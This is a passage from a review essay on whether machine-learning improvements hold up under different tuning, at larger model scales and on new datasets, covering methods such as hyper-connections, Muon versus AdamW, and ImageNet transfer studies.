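Some of the methods that Zhao and colleagues tested differ from the published ones. Softpick, the one winner that also worked in the larger network, is an example. In Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, the formula is:

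weight of token i = max(exp(sᵢ) − 1, 0) / Σ |exp(sⱼ) − 1|

Zhao and colleagues instead computed the ordinary softmax weights, subtracted 1/n for n tokens, and replaced negative results with zero. For scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the original formula gives weights of 0.73, 0.20, 0 and 0, while the re-implementation gives 0.39, 0, 0 and 0.

Zuhri and colleagues found that their version matched softmax with 340 million weights but did clearly worse with 1.8 billion, scoring 43.5% on LAMBADA against softmax's 49.4%. They had reused softmax's hyperparameters and don't know whether other values would have helped. The 2026 study found a gain for a related function but did not reproduce the published method.

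The re-implementation of hyper-connections left out an important part of the method, the learned mixing of the parallel streams before each layer, because the shared code had no access to a layer's input. *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the method, reports that the loss rose by 0.021 when these mixing weights were not trained. That is most of the reduction of about 0.03 that the full method had achieved.

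Zhao and colleagues suggest that hyper-connections may need very large models, and cite a success with 671 billion weights. But Zhu and colleagues found gains in models of 1 and 7 billion weights without changing the baseline's training configuration. Other groups have since confirmed gains from fuller versions. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) used one recipe for all methods and found that hyper-connections lowered the loss of a 1-billion-weight model from 2.894 to 2.807. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that they raised a 15-billion-weight model's average score on five benchmarks from 52.4 to 55.8. The missing part therefore seems to explain the failure better than the size of the network does.

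The case of attention residuals is less clear. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the method, reported gains on every task tested. Each layer takes a weighted average of earlier outputs, and sets the weights by comparing those outputs with a learned list of numbers called a query. Sebastian Raschka's *Attention Residuals* explains that the queries start at zero, so all earlier outputs begin with equal weight. Zhao and colleagues started from small random queries instead, and also divided the comparison scores by the square root of the network's width, a step absent from the standard formula in *Depth Memory* (2026).

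The random start is unlikely to have caused the failure by itself, because after the division the initial scores differ by only about 0.02, so the weights start out nearly equal. The division might have done more harm, because it makes every score about 45 times smaller, which could make it harder for a layer to learn to pick out one useful earlier output. Training the same network without the division would be a simple test.

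Luo and colleagues found that attention residuals lowered the loss of their largest model by 0.134 when the queries started at zero. In an earlier experiment with random queries and a different collection of text, attention residuals raised it by 0.105, even when each method had its own best learning rate. Because both the queries and the text differed, the experiments can't show which mattered. The failure Zhao and colleagues saw may therefore be a real effect of one setting, but it is poor evidence that the method fails in general.

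Some companies have adopted the two methods despite these results. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), the 93-layer language model Kimi K3 uses attention residuals. Zhang and colleagues report that Tencent's own Hy4 preview model uses a simplified form of hyper-connections.

### One recipe for all, or tuning for each

Neither study tuned each change individually. A method that needs a lower learning rate than the baseline would look useless in such a test, or might fail to train, as HybridNorm did. Researchers disagree about whether such a result shows a flaw in the test or in the method.

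Narang and colleagues argued that a useful improvement should work across a reasonable range of hyperparameters. Someone who adds a new component to a large model may not be able to do hundreds of trial runs. A fixed recipe also prevents the uneven tuning that had made newer designs look better than the LSTM, which is why Zhao and colleagues kept theirs fixed.

Narang and colleagues tuned one method, the Universal Transformer. With the standard recipe, its loss after the first eighth of training was 2.40, compared with 2.182 for the baseline. They tried 25 other configurations, and only two had a loss below 2.40. The best reached 2.265, mainly by applying the repeated block 2 times instead of 16, which removed much of what made the design distinctive. Tuning did not bring the loss down to the baseline's, but this one case is weak evidence about whether tuning would help the other 40 methods.

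They also argued that if hyperparameters were the main problem, a few of the methods should have suited the recipe by luck. This assumes the recipe was arbitrary, but it came from T5, an earlier Google model with an ordinary Transformer design, so it probably suited the baseline better than most of the alternatives. Zhao and colleagues similarly point out that the changes that transfer do so under the shared recipe, but their experiment could not have found changes that need a different one.

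The history of batch normalisation supports tuning the training settings separately for each change to a model. Much of its benefit came from the higher learning rates it made possible, which a test with fixed settings would have missed. Whether dropout helped a residual network also depended on the penalty on large weights. Residual connections, however, helped deep networks trained with exactly the same settings as the baseline.

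A test with a fixed recipe measures what people gain if they add the method and change nothing else, while a test with equal tuning measures what the method can do at its best. When the fixed recipe favours the baseline, success is strong evidence for the method, but failure is only weak evidence against it.

A small search with the same budget for every network, including the baseline, would be a reasonable compromise. Luo and colleagues tried several learning rates for each of their methods and found that the ranking did not depend on the methods sharing one rate. In the Tencent study, each run with 1.2 billion weights took about 16 hours on eight chips. Trying two more learning rates for all 20 networks would have added 40 runs, or about 27 days on eight chips.

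## Whether gains persist in larger models

HybridNorm improved a Transformer with 1.2 billion weights, but a Transformer with 3 billion weights failed to train with it. Developers of the largest models can seldom test every method at full size because each training run is so expensive. They mostly choose methods by testing them on much smaller models and rely on the gains to persist.

### How a gain can change with size

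Researchers often express such improvements as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a method cuts the computation needed to reach a given performance. Suppose a standard recipe needs 1,000 hours on one chip to bring a small language model's loss down to 3.0, and a new method needs only 500. The gain is 2. If a larger model needs 100,000 hours to reach a loss of 2.5 with the standard recipe and 80,000 with the new method, the gain has shrunk to 1.25.

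Scaling laws show how this can happen. With computation C, the loss of the standard recipe roughly follows:

L = E + A × C^(−a)

E is the loss that no model can get below, and the exponent a determines how fast the rest of the loss falls. If the new method has its own constants, B and b, then the standard recipe needs this many times more computation to match it:

gain = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

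When the two exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every value of C. Even small differences between them have a large effect. If b is 5% larger than a, a method with a gain of 1.4 in a small test has a gain of 2.0 with a thousand times the computation. If b is 5% smaller, the gain falls to 1.0, which means the method no longer helps.

A method's gain can grow with model size because the method solves a problem that small networks don't have. Residual connections made almost no difference to the accuracy of an 18-layer network but substantially improved that of a 34-layer one. A gain can also shrink because larger networks don't need the method. Or it may only appear to change because the researcher reused the small model's hyperparameters on a large model that needs different ones.

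*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a group that accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion weights from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. Most such predictions concern the loss, which falls smoothly with size. Small experiments alone cannot establish that a result will extend to larger models, so confirming it requires training a few larger ones.

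### AdamW and Muon

Optimisers, the rules for updating the weights, are a good test case, because several groups have compared the same ones at different sizes. AdamW has been the standard choice for language models for years. For every weight, it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and computes:

new weight = old weight − η × m / (√v + ε) − η × λ × old weight

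Dividing by √v gives all the weights steps of similar size, whether their gradients are usually large or small. The last term, called weight decay, pulls each weight slightly towards zero, and λ sets its strength.

AdamW handles each weight separately, while newer optimisers such as Muon use the fact that a layer's weights form a matrix. Suppose a layer has four weights, and its averaged gradient has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). This gradient is the sum of two patterns. In the first, which has strength 3, all four numbers move together. In the second, which has strength 1, the numbers on the diagonal move one way and the other two move the opposite way. If the gradient stays the same for a while, AdamW's step is proportional to the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), which contains only the stronger pattern. Muon gives both patterns equal strength, so its step is proportional to the matrix with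 rows (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Muon does this for large matrices by approximating the result with a series of matrix multiplications. SOAP, a related optimiser, first rotates the gradient so that its patterns line up with the coordinates, then applies a rule like AdamW's. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) explain in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that both approaches keep a few strong patterns from dominating the update. Both need extra computation at every step, and SOAP also needs much more memory than AdamW.

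### Does Muon's advantage shrink?

The developers of these and other new optimisers had mostly claimed speeds 1.4 to 2 times that of AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) checked these claims by comparing ten newer optimisers with a carefully tuned AdamW. They first released the study in 2025 and revised it in October 2026. (Lead author Kaiyue Wen is not the Wen of the forecasting study described earlier.)

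Much of the claimed speedup came from weak baselines. Several papers had copied a training recipe from OpenAI's GPT-3. Tuning only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. Using the same hyperparameters for every optimiser would also have been unfair, because the best values differ. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, even though the two optimisers are fairly similar.

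Wen and colleagues tuned every optimiser by changing one hyperparameter at a time, keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeating until no change did. They did this in six settings with up to about 500 million weights, and ran a shorter search in six more. For models with 1.2 billion weights, they predicted the best hyperparameters from formulas fitted to the smaller ones. They converted differences in loss into speedups by working out how many more tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss.

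The best optimiser trained models with 0.1 billion weights about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion weights. At the larger size, it no longer produced better results on tasks, with AdamW averaging 67.15% on ten benchmarks and Muon 66.98%. A formula fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with 7 billion weights and about 20 training tokens per weight.

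That prediction depends on the hyperparameters of the larger models. Wen and colleagues checked their hyperparameter formulas with a full search at 1.2 billion weights only for AdamW, where the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. If the formulas worked less well for Muon, Muon's advantage would appear to shrink as models grew, even if it didn't.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argued that something like this had happened. They used networks with the same widths and depths as in the earlier study, and tuned each optimiser thoroughly on the smallest, which had 190 million weights. For larger networks, they adjusted the learning rate using theory about very wide networks, and made the weight decay at each step inversely proportional to the width. With these rules, Muon,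 SOAP and a third matrix-based optimiser, Shampoo, were all about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at every size up to 1.4 billion weights. When they left the hyperparameters unchanged as the networks grew, the advantage quickly disappeared.

How to adjust the learning rate and weight decay for a larger model depends on the optimiser. As a network gets wider, AdamW needs a lower learning rate (η), while Muon's best rate for most layers stays about the same. Each step shrinks the weights by a fraction η × λ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. This shrinkage weakens automatically with AdamW because η falls, but with Muon researchers have to lower λ. When Qiu and colleagues scaled Muon with the rules that suit AdamW, its advantage over AdamW fell below a factor of 1.1 in a model with 1.4 billion weights.

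Wen and colleagues retuned only Muon's learning rate for larger models, because a single weight decay value had come close to the best loss at all the smaller sizes. Keeping weight decay fixed may explain part of the disagreement. The two groups also used different data, batch sizes and amounts of training, so nobody can attribute the disagreement to weight decay alone.

Small errors in tuning matter because the loss falls so slowly with computation. Qiu and colleagues point out that the exponent a can be as low as 0.05 for language models. A 2% change in the loss then changes the estimated computation by about 40% (2%/0.05), which is as large as Muon's whole advantage. Doubling or halving the learning rate or weight decay of their larger models never improved the loss, which is direct evidence that they had tuned those models well. Their result is therefore the better evidence on whether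 Muon's advantage can last up to 1.4 billion weights. The advantage may still shrink for a developer who adopts Muon without the right scaling rules.

### The dispute over batch size

A third comparison, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, produced a different ranking. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models, with up to 720 million weights. At the largest size, the best optimisers were AdEMAMix and MARS, two modified versions of AdamW that do not use the matrix structure of the weights. Wen and colleagues had found that Muon beat MARS, but they had not tested AdEMAMix.

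They suggested that batch size explained most of the conflict. Their own batches contained at least 400,000 tokens, whereas Semenov and colleagues tuned most thoroughly with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens. MARS is designed to reduce gradient noise, so it should have an advantage with small batches.

The results for MARS do not fit this explanation well. In Semenov and colleagues' experiments, MARS did poorly with the smallest batches and improved greatly when they made the batches eight times larger. It was also among the best optimisers in the models with 720 million weights, where the batches contained a million tokens. Qiu and colleagues did not test MARS, but they found Muon's steady advantage over AdamW with batches of about 131,000 tokens.

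Tuning is a more likely cause. Wen and colleagues found that the best learning rates for their models with 520 million weights were 0.004 to 0.008, while Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002 for their larger models, chosen partly on the basis of smaller models. Wen and colleagues also gave Muon a separate learning rate for the layer that turns tokens into numbers. The version of Muon also matters. Semenov and colleagues found that the basic version did worse than AdamW with small batches, and that applying weight decay to all the weights made Muon much better.

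### Muon in very large models

Moonshot AI has since used a variant of Muon to train a far larger model, Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights and has been released. This shows that Muon can train a very large model, but not how large the gain is, because there is no matching model trained with AdamW.

Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA compared the optimisers Muon and AdamW on models that use only some of their weights for each token. One has 30 billion weights and uses 3 billion per token. With equal batch sizes, Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW. Training with Muon also gave an average of 82.5% on mathematics benchmarks, against 79.7% with AdamW, and the two tied on coding.

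Results were more mixed for a model with 72 billion weights. With Muon, it scored 63.5% on coding, compared with 59.0% with AdamW, but 80.8% on mathematics, compared with 84.0%. The batch size in this comparison was also twice as large for Muon. In both models, Khona and colleagues set Muon's learning rate by matching the size of its updates to AdamW's, without tuning it separately. Their results count against the idea that Muon stops helping above a billion weights, but they do not include a compute-equivalent gain to compare with the 1.1 and 1.4.

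They also describe a flaw in SOAP that becomes serious only in large models. The standard code saves time by updating the rotation only occasionally and leaving out the newest gradient. In a model with 621 million weights and large batches, this made the loss oscillate early in training, but the oscillations died down. In a model with 8 billion weights, training diverged. Updating the rotation at every step with the current gradient fixed the problem. Someone who tested SOAP only on the smaller model could easily have dismissed the oscillations as harmless.

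Most of these comparisons don't show whether Muon saves time, because they count tokens or leave out the optimiser's own work. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that efficient code can keep the extra time per step below 10%, but even 10% would cancel out a 1.1-fold speedup. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that Muon beat AdamW in all 20 comparisons of small models trained on equal data. With equal training time, AdamW won on language and Muon won on images. The standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time.

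*Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found the same conflict in much larger networks, which generate images or video from random noise. Muon had the lower loss after equal numbers of steps at all four sizes, from 1.3 to 15 billion weights, but each step took longer, which cancelled some or all of that advantage when training was measured in hours.

Favourable circumstances also contributed to Moonshot's success. According to *Dion3* (2026), the company's software happened to store the weights in a way that suited Muon, most of the matrices in its models were small, and its method of dividing the work among chips spread out Muon's computations with little overhead. More recent versions of the software no longer store the weights this way.

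### How much each change contributed to language models

Some gains in language models stayed the same size as models got larger, and others grew. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, revised 2026), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to work out how much of the progress came from each change. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an older alternative, tried several learning rates, and measured the extra computation needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

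| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
| --- | --- |
| Normalising before each layer instead of after the addition | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions instead of the original encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of an ordinary feed-forward layer | 1.17 |
| RMS norm instead of layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Choice among common learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

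None of these gains reaches a factor of 2. Multiplied together, the separate gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, imply that the modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9.

The main reason may be that the parts of a modern Transformer suit one another. Gundlach and colleagues compare the experiment to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Removing one part from a well-matched set reduces performance by more than that part originally improved it. Adding up the effects of single ablations therefore exaggerates the parts' combined effect, much as multiplying them does here.

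The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The total of 7.9 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, whereas the separate gains come from single training runs. Using single runs for the total as well gives 5.9. For the changes made to the Transformer after 2017, the total predicted from the separate gains is 3.55, and the measured total is 1.33 from the fitted curves or 2.7 from single runs. All the measured totals are below the predictions, but 1.33 and 2.7 are quite different estimates of how much the post-2017 changes achieved.

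Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million to find out which gains depend on size. As computation grew, the old and new Transformers improved at nearly the same rate, with exponents of 0.089 and 0.093, so the later changes helped about equally at every size. LSTMs improved more slowly, with an exponent of 0.067. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. By the formula above, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in computation.

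### Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling

The second gain that grew with model size came from a better way to divide training computation between model size and amount of training text. Training a Transformer takes roughly 6 × N × D floating-point operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The same amount of computation can therefore train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more.

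In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in training compute (C) into a larger model, with the number of weights growing as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens only as C^0.27. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that weights and tokens should grow about equally, a rule named after their model Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10²² operations as a typical budget for notable models in 2023. At that budget, their version of the Kaplan rule gives about 50 billion weights and 43 billion tokens, while their version of the Chinchilla rule gives about 6 billion weights and 370 billion tokens.

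Their formula gives a gain from switching of 1.2 for a budget of 10²⁰ operations and 3.7 for the larger budget. The Kaplan rule was itself drawn from small models and did not hold for large ones. Later researchers traced the error partly to the models' small size, and partly to leaving out some of the weights and using a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

### How far the historical estimate can be trusted

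Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the 2023 budget and found a total gain since the LSTM of a factor of about 3,360. The move to Transformers accounted for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule for 3.7, and all the changes that do not depend on size for 2.6. The last figure includes an estimate from other papers for models that use only some of their weights at a time. In an earlier analysis of published models, the total was 22,000.

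The 3,360 figure is much less certain than the 7.9, because the 2023 budget is at least tens of thousands of times larger than any in the experiments. To test how much the total depends on the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents, Gundlach and colleagues changed that difference by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, where they had measurements. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two gains that grow with size made up most of the total in every version, so that conclusion is more certain than any of the multipliers.

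The estimate could also be wrong because of poorly scaled hyperparameters, which made Muon's advantage shrink as models grew. If Gundlach and colleagues scaled the LSTM's hyperparameters poorly, the Transformer's advantage would seem to grow faster than it really does. They tuned the learning rate at many sizes for both designs, but they acknowledge that researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs.

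The measured gain also depends on the baseline. By one estimate, the efficiency of recent models that use only some of their weights at a time rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. The same models have a twofold gain over ordinary Transformers, and that gain does not grow from year to year.

### Improvements found by AI agents

AI agents can now run hundreds of small experiments without supervision, so it matters more whether gains found in small models carry over to large ones. Kahn (2026) describes an early example in *'The Karpathy Loop'*. The researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent run 700 experiments on a small language model over two days, and it found 20 changes that shortened training. Applied together, these changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. At least part of the gain therefore carried over, although the larger model was still small by current standards.

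Similar evidence exists for the choice of training text. *AutoData* (2026) reports that the recipes an agent found for selecting text using a small GPT-2 model also worked at several other model sizes. Their exact ranking is less dependable. In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), recipes that did well with a 1.5-billion-weight model mostly remained competitive at 7 billion, but one recipe that scored 4.3 points below another at the smaller size scored 1.1 points above it at the larger one.

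Some findings in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reversed in a larger network. With 5.8 million weights on CIFAR-10, the agent gained 0.68 points by removing mixup, which blends pairs of training images. With 22 million weights on CIFAR-100, it gained 0.77 points by adding mixup back. The dataset changed along with the network size, and the larger number of classes is a plausible cause of the reversal. The agent did not notice that its earlier conclusions might no longer apply, and re-tested them only after a person told it to.

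The most detailed re-test lengthened training but kept the models the same size. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) had agents improve a small language-model program in experiments that allowed ten minutes of training each. They then trained six of the winning programs for an hour, without further changes. After 30 minutes, the six programs had needed 28% to 43% less training time, data or updates than the original program to reach the same quality, but by the end of the hour all six had fallen behind it.

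The agents had chosen learning rate schedules that suited short runs, which explains much of this reversal. In one program, the rate reached zero after about 24 minutes and the network stopped learning. A long run with those schedules is therefore weak evidence about the other changes in the programs.

Chen and colleagues also gave an agent a library of ideas from all the earlier searches and let it combine and adjust them for one-hour runs. The resulting model had as many weights as the original, about 50 million, and scored clearly better on new text, with 0.911 bits per byte compared with 0.930. However, the agent had tuned the combination for one-hour runs, and nobody has yet reported whether it also helps a much larger model.

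## Whether gains carry over to new datasets and fields

New data can undermine a result in two ways. A trained network may make more mistakes on new photographs than on its original test set, or a method may lose its advantage over the baseline when researchers retrain both on another dataset. Only the second problem would show that the gain does not transfer. The photograph classifier could have either problem alone. Its error could double on new photographs while it still beat the baseline by 0.4 points, or stay at 7.6% while a retrained baseline caught up.

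### Accuracy falls while the ranking holds

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, the best-known study of the first problem, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could, using the same image sources and labelling instructions, and collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then tested networks from a decade of research, all trained on the original training images.

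| Network | Original test set | New test set | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10: random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| CIFAR-10: residual network, 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 points |
| CIFAR-10: best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| ImageNet: AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet: VGG with batch normalisation, 19 layers | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 points |
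| ImageNet: residual network, 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |

Recht and colleagues split each drop into three parts:

change in error = effect of test-set tuning + effect of different images + sampling error

Sampling error is too small to explain the drops, since with 10,000 images it should stay within about 1 point 95% of the time. Later networks lost the least accuracy, whereas test-set tuning should have made them lose the most, because researchers had made them after many more rounds of tuning on the same test images. The remaining explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the networks recovered almost all of their original accuracy.

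The ranking of the networks hardly changed, and a straight line describes the relation between old and new scores well. For CIFAR-10 it is:

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

If the photograph classifier followed this line, its error would rise from 7.6% to about 16.5%, and the baseline's from 8.0% to about 17.2%. The gain would grow from 0.4 percentage points to almost 0.7, but it would shrink from 5% to about 4% as a share of the baseline's errors. A test set of 2,000 images would be too small to confirm a gain of this size, because the standard error of a single score at that accuracy is about 0.8 points.

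These results suggest that the gains were not specific to the original test images, but every network had still learned from the original training images. A method that happened to suit that training set would keep its advantage on the new test set too. To check whether the gains depend on the training set, researchers have to retrain the networks on different data.

### Training the same designs on different images

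In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could while keeping its size, with 1,000 classes and about 1,000 images for each. ImageNet's classes overlap heavily (147 of them are kinds of dog), and people checked its labels. For ImageNot, a program chose web images by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels. None of ImageNot's classes appear in ImageNet. A network trained to tell which of the two datasets an image came from was right 97% of the time.

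Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known designs, from AlexNet to recent ones such as the Vision Transformer, from random weights on the new dataset, ImageNot. All nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy was much lower, at roughly 40% for AlexNet and 60% for the best network, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet. But the best network was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. When they divided every score by AlexNet's, the two sets of results fell almost exactly on a line, with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99. The gap between the worst and best networks did shrink in absolute terms, from 28 percentage points on ImageNet to about 20 on ImageNot.

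The experimenters knew which order to expect, and could have kept adjusting a network until it ranked where they expected. To prevent this, they fixed the number of tuning runs per network in advance and agreed to widen the search only if a network failed to train, in which case they would widen it for every network. This makes the matching order much more convincing than it would be after open-ended tuning.

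The ImageNot experiment does not fully separate the designs from their training recipes, because each design kept most of its recipe from ImageNet. AlexNet, VGG and the residual network had 90 passes through the data with a simple recipe, while the two most accurate networks had 600 passes, blended training images and averaged weights. In experiments by Bello and colleagues, modern training produced most of the improvement in an old residual network, so some of the advantage that carried over to ImageNot may come from the recipes. Training length alone did not decide the order, since the small MobileNet also had 600 passes and came seventh.

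Salaudeen and Hardt also tested only influential designs, using availability in public software collections as a sign of popularity. Their result therefore covers designs that had already lasted. It is good evidence that the main steps of progress on ImageNet were not specific to ImageNet, but it can't show how often an ordinary published gain would survive the same test.

### Datasets on which better ImageNet networks hardly help

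*Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) reports a much less encouraging result. The researchers took 19 networks trained on ImageNet, with accuracies from 57% to 83%, and fine-tuned them (continued training them) on six smaller datasets. These datasets contain images collected for a practical purpose, whereas most benchmarks use images gathered from the web. They extensively tuned the learning rate, its schedule, the optimiser and the weight decay for each network.

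The table gives the slope of a line fitted to the networks with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet. The measures of success differ, but all run from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Expected gain for each 10 points on ImageNet |
| --- | --- |
| Proteins in microscope images | 2.9 points |
| Animals photographed by camera traps | 1.1 points |
| Melanoma in photographs of skin | 0.5 points |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.2 points |
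| Eye damage caused by diabetes | 0.1 points |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.0 points |

On the last four, networks designed after VGG brought little or no progress. Even on the first two, ImageNet accuracy predicted individual networks' results poorly, with correlations of only 0.26 and 0.17. The trend looked strong on all six datasets when Fang and colleagues included the weakest networks, such as AlexNet. Progress on ImageNet therefore mostly stopped carrying over after the early networks.

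A flat line could mean that the networks had no mistakes left to correct. That is probably true for the satellite images, where every network above 60% on ImageNet scored at least 98.5%. For eye damage, there was still room to improve. The winner of a public competition had scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with doctors' ratings, partly by combining several networks. Fang and colleagues raised the score of a 50-layer residual network to 0.896 by adding training images, enlarging them and distorting them more. With the same changes, a 152-layer network scored 0.890, so the extra depth did not help.

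VGG has at most 19 layers, a depth at which plain networks still train reasonably well. Residual connections help mainly by making deeper networks possible, so if a task gains nothing from extra depth, it will gain little from them. These results therefore don't count against residual connections, even though VGG is the older design.

The result also depended on the measure. On the melanoma images, Fang and colleagues found that networks that did better on ImageNet had a clearer advantage in plain accuracy than in the competition's own measure, which is better suited to data where few images show the disease.

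### Datasets that reverse the order

In some cases the order of networks on one dataset is even reversed on another. In *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) trained 500 randomly generated networks, all needing about the same amount of computation, from random weights on ImageNet and eight other datasets. They compared the rankings with a rank correlation, which is 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for exactly opposite ones. They repeated the comparison using cut-down versions of ImageNet with 100, 10, 5 or 2 classes, choosing the version closest to each dataset.

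| Dataset | Classes | Correlation with ImageNet | Correlation with the closest version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insect species | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Coral reefs | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Cracks in concrete | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Natural scenes | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Power lines | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

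Choosing a network for detecting power lines by its ImageNet score would, on average, have given worse results than choosing one at random. Differences in random seed did not cause this. When Tuggener and colleagues trained two of the designs 250 times each on CIFAR-10, the two sets of scores hardly overlapped.

Depth explains part of the reversal. The best networks on ImageNet had at least ten blocks of layers, while the best on the power-line, natural-scene and CIFAR-100 datasets had fewer than ten. On those datasets, error rose with depth. The deeper networks also did worse on their training images, so overfitting does not explain their higher error.

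All 500 networks used residual blocks and the same simple training recipe, but they varied in depth and width. The study is strong evidence that the best depth depends on the dataset, so a whole design copied from one dataset may not suit another. It does not test whether the benefit of residual connections carries over to new datasets, because it included no networks without them.

### What could reconcile the results

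Tuggener and colleagues report that matching the number of classes raised the average correlation from 0.19 to 0.51. Reducing the number of classes also leaves fewer images, so they made another version of ImageNet with all 1,000 classes but only ten images in each. This version matched the small datasets much less well than the ten-class version did, which suggests that dataset size had less influence than the number of classes. ImageNot has the same number of classes and images as ImageNet, so both factors made a matching order more likely.

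Fang and colleagues doubt that class count explains their results, because they found a strong trend on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. Their six datasets were also about as large as those in earlier studies that found strong trends. They suspect that the origin of the images matters more, since ImageNet and most benchmarks come from the web. ImageNot also comes from the web, so its result is compatible with theirs. But this explanation does not fit the results for the 500 networks, which ranked almost the same on museum photographs of insects as on ImageNet, while their ranking on CIFAR-10, which comes from the web, was unrelated to their ImageNet ranking.

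Fang and colleagues also started from networks already trained on ImageNet, while the other two groups started from random weights. This difference can't easily explain why Fang and colleagues' results were less encouraging, because when Tuggener and colleagues trained their networks on ImageNet first, the rankings became more similar to ImageNet's wherever the extra training greatly reduced the error. On CIFAR-10, the correlation hardly changed.

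The range of networks is probably the most important difference. As in the earlier formula for a gain, suppose that a network's score on a dataset is the sum of a general part, which is the same everywhere, and a local part, which is independent from one dataset to the next. The correlation between scores on two datasets is then:

correlation = variance of general part / (variance of general part + variance of local part)

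If the general part has a standard deviation of 8 points across networks and the local part 1 point, the correlation is 64/65, or 0.98. If both have a standard deviation of 1 point, it is 0.5, and if the general part's falls to half a point while the local part's stays at 1, it is 0.2. These figures are illustrative, but the nine designs in ImageNot resemble the first case, because they span a decade of progress and a range of 28 points. The 500 networks had the same kind of block, recipe and computation, which removed most of the general differences and left the local ones.

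This explains why CIFAR-10 can rank famous networks much as ImageNet does but rank random ones quite differently. It does not explain negative correlations, which independent local parts cannot produce. A negative correlation requires some property, such as depth, that helps on one dataset and hurts on another. It also does not explain the flat lines that Fang and colleagues found, because leaving out the weak networks automatically lowers a correlation but would not by itself flatten the slope.

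The comparison with the 500 networks is more relevant to the photograph classifier, because the classifier's two versions are almost the same network and differ by 0.4 points. A small effect specific to one dataset could reverse their order on another, and the near-perfect agreement in ImageNot is little evidence against this. But researchers propose methods for a reason, so published methods could transfer more often than random changes in width.

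None of these four studies compared networks trained with and without a particular technique while keeping everything else the same. A direct test would make this comparison on many datasets, preferably including some with a quite different kind of data.

### Older graph networks catch up

Research on graphs comes closer to such a test. A graph here is a set of items, called nodes, joined by links, such as papers that cite one another or people who know one another. A common task is to predict a label for each node, such as a paper's subject, from information about the node and its neighbours.

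The graph convolutional network, or GCN, is an older design for this task. It keeps a list of numbers h for every node, and each layer mixes a node's list with those of its neighbours:

new hᵥ = σ( Σ hᵤW / √(dᵤdᵥ) )

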